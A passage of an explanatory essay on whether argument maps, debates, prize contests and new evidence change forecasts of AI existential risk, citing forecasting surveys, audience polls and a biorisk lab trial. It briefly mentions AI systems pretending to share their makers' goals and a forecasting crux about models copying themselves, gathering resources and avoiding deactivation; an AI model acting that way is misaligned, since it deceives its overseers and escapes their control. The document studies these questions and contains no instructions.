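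The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating such diagrams, rather than as a full Bayesian network. A team member explained why in *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A Bayesian network would have required experts to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no claim that depends on five others needs 32, one for each combination of answers. The team would also have had to specify which claims are independent once others are known, and redo large parts of the network if it got this wrong. Analytica is more flexible, but it passes information only along links that the modeller has drawn. If Ruth and Omar had used it, they would have had to add the reasoning from a warning back to misalignment themselves.

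The team reviewed the literature and consulted experts. The experts it thanked by name included Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo, and most of them already worked on AI safety or in the effective altruism movement. As with the 2019 diagram, committed skeptics seem to have had little part in deciding what the model contained.

The team had planned to ask experts for probabilities and use them to calculate the chance of each disaster, but left this work largely unfinished. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the series, explains why. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is little use if experts mean different things by the term, so the team wanted to understand their concepts first. It wrote AI safety terms on cards and asked people to sort them into groups while explaining their choices. The team had tried this only on its own members, and had not worked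 out how to summarise the results except by describing the conversations at length.

According to the post, the team aimed to understand debates rather than settle them, and the 2022 report similarly expressed hope for better discussions. Neither goal required the team to record whether anyone changed their mind.

Later descriptions sometimes credit the project with more. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a master's thesis on automating this kind of modelling, claims that some seemingly fundamental disagreements "evaporated" once people had to give numbers. It doesn't say whose disagreements these were, and the team's post describes asking outside experts as a future step. The thesis also estimates that each model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work, which would make it hard to build one for every participant in a debate.

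### A model that readers could fill in

In 2023 members of the project published a smaller model, with the numbers included, in *A model based approach to AI existential risk*. It is based on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the risk into six steps. Developers become able to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, they have strong incentives to do so, and safe versions prove much harder to build than dangerous ones. Some of these systems then do enormous damage, people permanently lose power to them, and the result is an existential catastrophe. The probability of each step assumes the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying all six gives the risk. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%.

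Readers can move sliders to enter their own six probabilities and compare the result with those of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' median was about 9%, but the results varied enormously. A few reviewers had no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps. A map can't show this kind of disagreement at one of its nodes, because the dispute is about which nodes to draw. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, still lists disagreement about both the structure of scenarios and the numbers as a key challenge.

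A model's structure can also skew its result. Suppose a catastrophe needs two things to go wrong, and you think the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The chance that both go wrong is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The mean is 25%, the same as if you had put each probability at 50%, but the median is 9%. Suppose instead that humanity survives only if two things go right, and you are just as unsure about each. The mean chance of catastrophe is then 75%, but the median is 91%. Uncertainty therefore lowers the median when you list what must go wrong and raises it when you list what must go right, while the mean stays the same. In the 2023 model, adding this kind of uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures reduced the median from 5% to about 0.75%, although the mean hardly changed.

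Decisions should use the mean, so this apparent fall in risk is an illusion. Even without that illusion, the choice of steps to list matters, because people easily forget other routes to an outcome. In 2023, the skeptics and the concerned participants each multiplied the probabilities of the steps that their opponents' outcome required. People at a workshop on the Carlsmith model thought its structure was biased towards optimism. They also found the third step ambiguous and suggested splitting it in two, so readers who entered different numbers for it may have been answering different questions.

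The project's members argued that models can overcome entrenched positions, citing a case from outside AI. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen, public agencies and others had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After modellers had them discuss specific assumptions and objectives, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on one plan, which California then wrote into law. This is evidence that the organisations changed what they would accept, but there was no comparison group, and they could agree on the plan without agreeing on any probability. For AI, the article reports the reviewers' estimates and comments from the workshop, but no forecasts from before and after anyone used the model.

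### Extracting the arguments from a podcast

*Why They Disagree*, which three business-school researchers published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, uses language models instead of hours of expert work. It analyzes statements about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. DeepSeek and Claude separately turned these statements into conclusions and the premises behind them, and GPT-4.1 produced the final version. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the models supplied because the speaker never stated it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

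For existential risk, the researchers had the models compare every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory and looked for the root of each contradiction, meaning a disagreement that would remain if the others were resolved. The table compares how often each main type of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement.

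| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

One such pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good AI systems to block the attacks of bad ones, much as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. The models traced their dispute to whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether friendly systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to an irreversible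 one.

The researchers did not test whether locating these questions changes anyone's beliefs, including those of bystanders. LeCun and Yampolskiy did not have to see the comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that a real conversation might remove some differences and open others. They say the method gives bystanders much of the map that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants took months to construct. They also expect disagreements about forecasts to shrink as evidence comes in. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's answers to the six-stage scenario give reason to doubt this, since the first four stages would have left the two men further apart.

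The transcripts might show some changes of mind. The researchers excluded 40 pairs in which one speaker had given both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about existential risk. Some of these speakers may have been guests who returned years later with a different view, though a person can also hold both conclusions at once.

### What a test would need

In a proper test, researchers would ask skeptics and concerned people for a probability of catastrophe and then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would work through a map of the arguments and enter their own numbers. The second would spend the same time reading the same arguments in ordinary prose. The third would only give forecasts.

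Everyone would give a direct forecast again at the end, and once more some weeks later. The organisers should not use the map's output as the second forecast, because people may not believe the figure their own inputs imply. If the map group and the prose group converged equally, the arguments would explain the convergence and the map would have added nothing. The organisers would also need people from both camps to agree on the diagram beforehand, or they might mistake the effect of a one-sided layout for persuasion. If the changes were as small as those in 2023, the organisers would need far more than 22 people to detect them.

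A partial test would have taken little extra work. Readers already entered six probabilities into the 2023 model, so it could have included a direct question about catastrophe before the sliders and repeated it after the result. The readers would have been volunteers interested in the subject, and there would have been no comparison group reading the argument as prose, but the answers would have shown whether people changed their forecasts when the result calculated from their own probabilities differed from their first answer.

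## Public debates, talks and prize contests

Some exercises try to change the minds of people who take no part in the argument, such as the audience at a talk or debate or the judges of a prize contest. These people have less pride at stake than someone who has just defended a position, and organisers can poll a whole audience at once. Organisers have tried such exercises with audiences at Harvard and in a Toronto concert hall, and with the staff of two large funders of AI safety research.

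### An hour at Harvard

The event Kestin and Soares studied took place on 11 March 2026 and lasted about an hour. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, summarising the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

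Attendees answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event. The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. It set no date. Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints of the seven answer bands. About 180 people attended, and the table covers the 89 who answered both times.

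| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median band | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Put the risk at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Strongly agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 chose the same band. The study's abstract reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the jump is that large because the bands are wide. The mean rose by 6.4 points, or about 0.26 in log-odds. That is slightly less than the 0.29 by which the concerned group's median fell during the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration.

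The event almost certainly caused the rise in the audience's estimates. Hardly any news could have reached people during the hour, and random variation would have sent about as many estimates down as up. It is harder to tell whether the arguments caused the rise. Soares is an advocate with a book on the subject, and he had most of the speaking time. He and the moderator are also authors of the study. A comparison group that sat in another room for an hour would probably have shown no change, so a more useful comparison would be an audience that heard an equally confident skeptic questioned in the same way. If that audience had lowered its estimates by six points, the result would be better evidence of the effect of listening to a confident expert than of the strength of the case for worry.

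Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they had really changed their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because people who were merely impressed by the speaker would probably feel more confident too. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among people who had known little about the subject before hearing one side's main spokesman for an hour.

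The audience was also unusual. Harvard publicised the talk mainly to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list, and people chose to attend an event with an alarming title. About half worked outside academia, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked the same question in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience's mean estimate of the risk was 50.5%, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

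The assumption of unimpeded development explains some of that difference. A person who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think the overall danger is small. The assumption also excluded one of the skeptics' main arguments in the 2023 collaboration, that people would react to a growing threat, so the poll could not measure whether the audience found that argument convincing.

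### Who moved at Harvard

After the event, the poll also asked how much people had previously heard or read about the argument that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The table shows the results by answer, with percentages converted to numbers of people. It omits the one person who had heard nothing. Based on the totals, that person must have moved up.

| Previous exposure | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change |
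|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The more exposure people had, the less their estimates rose. The four groups began with similar estimates, so starting closer to the top of the scale does not explain the smaller increases among more experienced people. After the talk, people with less exposure gave higher estimates than those with more.

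The fall among self-described experts is much less certain than the rise among newcomers. It comes from two people, and a mean change of −4 across ten people is about what would result if each of the two had dropped one band in the middle of the scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models, but call the result tentative. They report likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the experts, the ratio in favour of a downward trend is 4 to 1, the same as the evidence that a coin always lands tails, rather than being fair, after two tosses that both came up tails (2² = 4). Among the people who had heard a little, all nine who moved went up, which gives a ratio of 2⁹, or 512 to 1.

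Combining the two less experienced groups, and likewise the two more experienced groups, gives a more reliable comparison. Among the less experienced people, 21 of 46 moved up and 3 moved down. Among the more experienced, 7 of 42 moved up and 3 moved down. Exposure therefore clearly affected how many people Soares persuaded, but there is no good sign that it made anyone more likely to move away from him.

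The estimates of the nine people in the least exposed group went up by an average of about 20 points, or one band. The next group had already read a moderate amount, but its mean still rose by ten points. For that to happen, the 12 people in it who went up must have averaged an increase of at least 24 points, so some of them jumped two bands or more.

The question about exposure came after the event, which is a problem. Somebody who had just heard several new and persuasive arguments may have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while somebody who was unimpressed may have felt that they had heard it all before. If so, some of the pattern would exist because changing their minds affected how much exposure people reported. Asking the question as people arrived would have prevented this.

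### The Munk Debate

At Toronto's Munk Debates, the audience votes before and after each event, and the side that gains support wins. The resolution on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the resolution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

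The first vote was 67% for and 33% against, and 92% of the audience said they might change their minds. Karl von Wendt, who supported Bengio and Tegmark, reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. The video of the debate shows a final result of 61% to 39%, which the debate's web page later changed to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Others put the swing at four points, including Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week. A commenter on von Wendt's post suggested that rounding explained the difference.

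Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people replied to the email, or whether they resembled those who had voted in the hall. If 1,000 people picked at random from a much larger crowd had answered each time, and nobody had changed their mind, chance alone would still produce a gap of three points or more about one time in six. People who vote by email may also differ from the rest of an audience, and more voters would not correct that. Von Wendt thought the real shift might have been larger. He counted the raised hands visible behind the stage and found almost a tie, but that is a small part of the hall and his count was rough.

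The vote totals show only the net change in support, not how many people changed their minds. The Hub, a Canadian news site, was therefore wrong to conclude from them that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, in a report summarised by Munk Debates (2023). In a hall of 100 people, a fall from 67 to 64 could mean that three people switched sides, or that 20 people stopped supporting the resolution and 17 others began supporting it, so that 37 changed their minds. To tell these apart, the organisers would have had to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did.

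Yes-or-no votes also don't capture changes of degree. A listener whose estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 40% to 5% might vote for the resolution both times, because a 5% chance can reasonably count as a threat. Nor does the vote show which argument worked, because the speakers on the winning side disagreed with each other. By von Wendt's account, LeCun thought that superhuman AI was possible but that people would keep it under control, whereas Mitchell thought it was not coming in the foreseeable future. A listener who came to oppose the resolution could have accepted either view and rejected the other. Von Wendt suspected that the contrast made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage.

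His summary of the debate made a mistake common in this subject by listing Bengio's figure of 10% to 50% as the probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments. The figure was the probability of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Another commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments but moved towards Bengio anyway. He already knew and accepted the skeptics' points, while Bengio made a few arguments he had not fully considered. One person's account proves little, but if he was typical of well-informed listeners, the side that debates better could change fewer minds.

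### The Future Fund's prize for changing its mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency company FTX, offered large sums to anyone who could change its estimates about AI. The fund said that its beliefs about AI guided hundreds of millions of dollars in spending and had received too little outside scrutiny. It also wanted to test the common complaint that experts could easily explain what was wrong with worries about AI if they made the effort, which a large prize would presumably encourage.

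The table shows the fund's estimates and how far an entry had to move them to win $500,000.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI is developed by 2070, losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

An entrant who moved either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75% would have won $1.5 million. The estimates were Nick Beckstead's. He worked at the fund and noted that they did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the fund's backers.

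These thresholds were demanding. An entry had to divide Beckstead's odds of catastrophe by 2.3 to lower the first estimate from 15% to 7%, and triple them to raise it to 35%. None of the group medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament or its collaboration moved that far, although a few individuals did, including the concerned participant who went from 60% to 30%. The larger prize required dividing the odds by 5.7 or multiplying them by 17. For both prizes, winning by raising the estimate required stronger evidence than winning by lowering it.

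Unlike the tournament, the contest paid people directly for changing someone else's forecast. But Beckstead and his colleagues would judge whether their own minds had changed, and they acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in the field could admit a mistake. They therefore planned to have a separate panel of superforecasters review some entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would still pay at least $200,000.

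Beckstead was less clear about his cruxes. The announcement's answer to what could substantially change the fund's views was "We don't know." But he said he largely accepted Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument, and would probably update if someone persuaded him that its steps were much more or less likely than Carlsmith thought. He added that the published reviews of Carlsmith's work were helpful but would not have won any of the large prizes.

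The contest never produced a result. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Writers had posted entries by then. The posts listed under *Future Fund Worldview Prize* on the Alignment Forum include Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI would change the world without taking it over. Nobody knows whether any of these posts would have moved Beckstead's estimate to 7%.

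### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran its own contest the following spring, partly so that people who had begun work for the Future Fund's contest could still use it. The prizes totaled $225,000, less than half the value of a single large prize in the earlier contest. An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff from the global health and long-term risk teams judged the entries.

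Open Philanthropy (2023) published the judges' starting estimates as ranges. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, and those for an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ran from about 5% to about 50%, a tenfold difference. The contest was a good opportunity to see whether reading the same essays would bring the judges closer together.

There were no thresholds this time. Essays had to "substantively inform" a judge's thinking, which could mean changing an estimate, changing how widely the judge spread their uncertainty, clarifying a concept or identifying a crux, so an essay could win without changing anybody's probability. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether the essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

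The contest drew 135 entries, and Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners that September. Most gave reasons to worry less or expect AI later. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates would be higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. David Wheaton argued that AI systems were less than 1% likely to pretend to share their makers' goals by default. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. (It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.)

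Chris Leong, a reader, asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its views, since the list of winners suggested that it was now less worried. Jason Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view, and that even among the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He said the contest had sought the best challenges to its opinions, so it was no surprise that the winners were more skeptical than the judges. The winning essays therefore don't show which way the judges' views moved.

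Schukraft's answer is the organisers' only statement about the size of the change, and it is vague. "Not a ton" could describe a judge who went from 20% to 17%, or a panel on which one person moved a long way and the others stayed put. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways the rules described, and said the answer would be valuable even if none had. The announcement does not give the judges' estimates after the contest. The judges must have considered how far each essay had moved them, since the scoring depended on it, so providing a second set of figures would have taken little extra work.

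Readers also doubted that the judges had changed their views for good reasons. Daniel Eth, who had helped lead the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI within a few decades, and wondered what the judges had learned from the essay on interest rates. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest, thought another reader went too far in calling the essay nearly refuted. He argued that investors with a lot of money at stake had good reason to be right, so their opinion was at least some evidence.

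Another winner, Alex Bates, had combined people's estimates using an average that gives less weight to high estimates than a simple average does. Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the simple average, 9.7%, should have been the headline figure. Jaime Sevilla defended Bates's kind of average but thought he was wrong to treat the steps towards catastrophe as independent. Schukraft had warned that the judges did not accept every argument in the winning essays, and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Without knowing which arguments the judges accepted, readers could not tell which essays had persuaded anybody.

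### Do newcomers move more?

These cases suggest that people who are already familiar with AI risk or committed to a view on it change their minds less. At Harvard, people who had heard little about AI risk moved up by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal moved by three. Open Philanthropy's judges, who were choosing the strongest challenges to their employer's views, apparently moved little after reading some of the best essays available. Most of the committed participants in the 2023 collaboration also moved little.

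But the comparison between exercises is weak, because almost everything else about them differed as well. The Harvard audience heard one advocate for an hour, the collaboration's participants heard both sides for weeks, and Open Philanthropy's judges read essays that mostly argued against their own position. The Munk audience is the closest to a group of newcomers who heard both sides at equal length, and its net shift was about three points towards the skeptics. Newcomers might move towards a case when they hear only that one, and stay put when they hear both. It's also possible that many people moved in both directions and the changes cancelled out, or that the people who answered an email may not have been the same people who were in the hall.

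The comparison within the Harvard audience is better, because everyone heard the same things and answered the same question. But it measures familiarity with AI risk, not commitment to a view. People can read a lot about AI risk without making up their minds, and the more experienced people in that audience started with about the same range of estimates as everyone else. They may have moved less because their first answers already took Soares's arguments into account.

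A fair test would ask people on arrival how much they had read and how settled their opinion was, then randomly assign them to hear a speaker worried about AI risk, a skeptical one or both. If newcomers moved towards whichever speaker they heard and experienced people did not change their views, the difference would be due to the listeners and not to the strength of one side's case. Munk Debates emailed its audience after the debate, so it already had a way to ask them again some weeks later.

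## Whether later events moved beliefs that argument had not

Skeptics in the 2023 collaboration typically found theoretical arguments about AI unpersuasive, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the Forecasting Research Institute has gone back to forecasters with some of the new evidence. The forecasters now expect AI to matter more, and they slightly lowered their estimate of one kind of disaster after a disappointing laboratory result. It is less clear whether their estimates of extinction have changed, because the institute's follow-up surveys asked about other things.

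### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, on subjects from bioweapons to carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. The biggest surprises were in AI. Language models scored far higher than most participants had expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

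| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities makes the four results together about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, but this exaggerates the experts' advantage because the questions were not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which affected all four.

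The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' median was almost twice the superforecasters'. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

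The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so relying on the better forecasters would not have settled the dispute. People who forecast AI accurately may still have been more worried about it, because the accuracy scores also covered other subjects, such as hydrogen prices.

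The risk estimates in this comparison date from the tournament itself. The institute's account does not mention asking participants about extinction again, so it can't show whether a superforecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad became more worried afterwards. Any change would probably be modest, because the superforecasters' median rose only to 1% even when they assumed that AGI had arrived by 2070.

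Some questions due to resolve in 2030 may separate the groups more clearly. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### A panel asked the same question twice

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys several hundred AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Panel members do not debate the questions, so the surveys give a rough idea of how far opinions move as events unfold without an organised exercise.

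The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 survey, the first to repeat a question from the opening round. Panelists estimated AI's effect on society by 2040 by spreading their probability over the levels of a scale devised by the writer and forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 includes the rise of humans. The table gives the average expected level for people who answered both times.

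| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels in nine months. Both groups' forecasts rose, but the superforecasters' rose faster. In 2025, superforecasters most often considered a technology of the decade the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often chose a technology of the century.

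Many individual answers moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

A higher level does not necessarily mean more danger, since someone who moves from level 8 to level 9 could be expecting a golden age or a disaster. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The superforecasters, who had raised their estimate of AI's importance most, were also the most optimistic.

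The institute's post, despite its title, gives no earlier figure for the date of AGI, so it doesn't show how far timelines moved. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier than in the tournament and the experts' is four years later, but the surveys involved different people and defined advanced AI differently. The dates in the 2026 survey are also conditional on AGI arriving this century.

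The panel also forecast a measure of AI ability kept by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which was nearly all the progress the panel had expected by the end of the year.

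The institute's post contains no forecasts of extinction or other catastrophe, new or repeated. The institute has mostly studied particular dangers in separate projects, where it can recruit people who know the subject, but it has said that the panel will get some questions on risk.

### A warning sign that came years early

One of those separate projects was close to an ideal test. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The resulting paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year. Participants also estimated the risk if language models reached certain levels of ability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the condition that a model matched a top team of virologists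 on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, established this in the months after the survey.

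If the experts had changed their beliefs as they predicted, their median would have risen fivefold, or by about 1.6 in log-odds. That is more than five times as large as the fall in the concerned group's median during the 2023 collaboration. But the institute's account reports no second survey, so it gives only the predicted change.

A later survey gives indirect evidence. Some time after August 2025, when the o3 result was already public, the institute asked 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, the same as before, although the new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

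These were not necessarily the same people, and 30 of the 77 were superforecasters, so the comparison is loose. Still, if experts generally thought that the o3 result multiplied the danger by five, the figure would probably be higher. Some of them may not have heard about the result. Others may have decided, once a model had passed the test, that the test meant less than they had thought, as Kahneman and Treisman did with unwelcome experiments.

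Or they may have been counting on safeguards. In the earlier study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. A person who expected governments and companies to respond could therefore believe that AI had become more dangerous and still give a low overall figure.

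### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

The later survey had a proper second round. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, was running a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks, the necessary materials and very little instruction. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several language models, including some with their biological safeguards removed. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, all steps in reconstructing a dangerous one.

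Before the results came out, the institute asked its 77 forecasters to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists, who do this kind of work, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

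Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues say in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but by their own count only 26 of the 65 did, while 30 gave the same figure and 9 raised theirs.

The movement was small but probably real, because chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 26 to 9 less than one time in 100. The median fell by only 0.1 percentage points. In log-odds it fell by about 0.41, more than the concerned group's median fell during eight weeks of debate in 2023.

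Forecasters cut their estimates of what beginners could do with AI by far more than their estimates of the chance of an outbreak, which also depends on whether somebody wants to start one and whether anyone stops them. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the people with language models to succeed in the 2025 trial. After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

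The forecasters also said how they would respond to more alarming evidence. If a repeat of the trial found that a quarter of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Nobody can yet check whether they would raise their estimates that much, and the o3 result gives some reason to doubt it.

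The forecasts were also closer together in the second survey. In the first, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, and Parry and colleagues found a substantially narrower range in the second. But participants had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial's results. Some may have moved towards the middle because they saw that they were outliers, which would have happened even without the trial. Separating the two effects would have required showing a random half of the forecasters only the trial's results.

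This is better evidence than the panel's that a concrete result can change an estimate of disaster, because the forecasters had predicted the result themselves and had thought about what it would mean for the danger before it arrived. It doesn't show that the 2023 skeptics would become more worried after an alarming result, as they had promised, because the trial was reassuring. An outbreak that kills 100,000 people is also much less severe than human extinction, and forecasters may find it easier to connect laboratory evidence with the smaller disaster.

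### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The strongest crux that the two camps shared was expected to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, the crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a project with similar aims would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%.

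METR's measurements of task length are relevant because a system that copied itself and earned the money to keep running would have to carry out long chains of steps without help. But they don't satisfy the crux as worded. A model can finish three hours of programming work without being able to earn money, and METR's figure for Mythos doesn't measure whether people could shut the model down.

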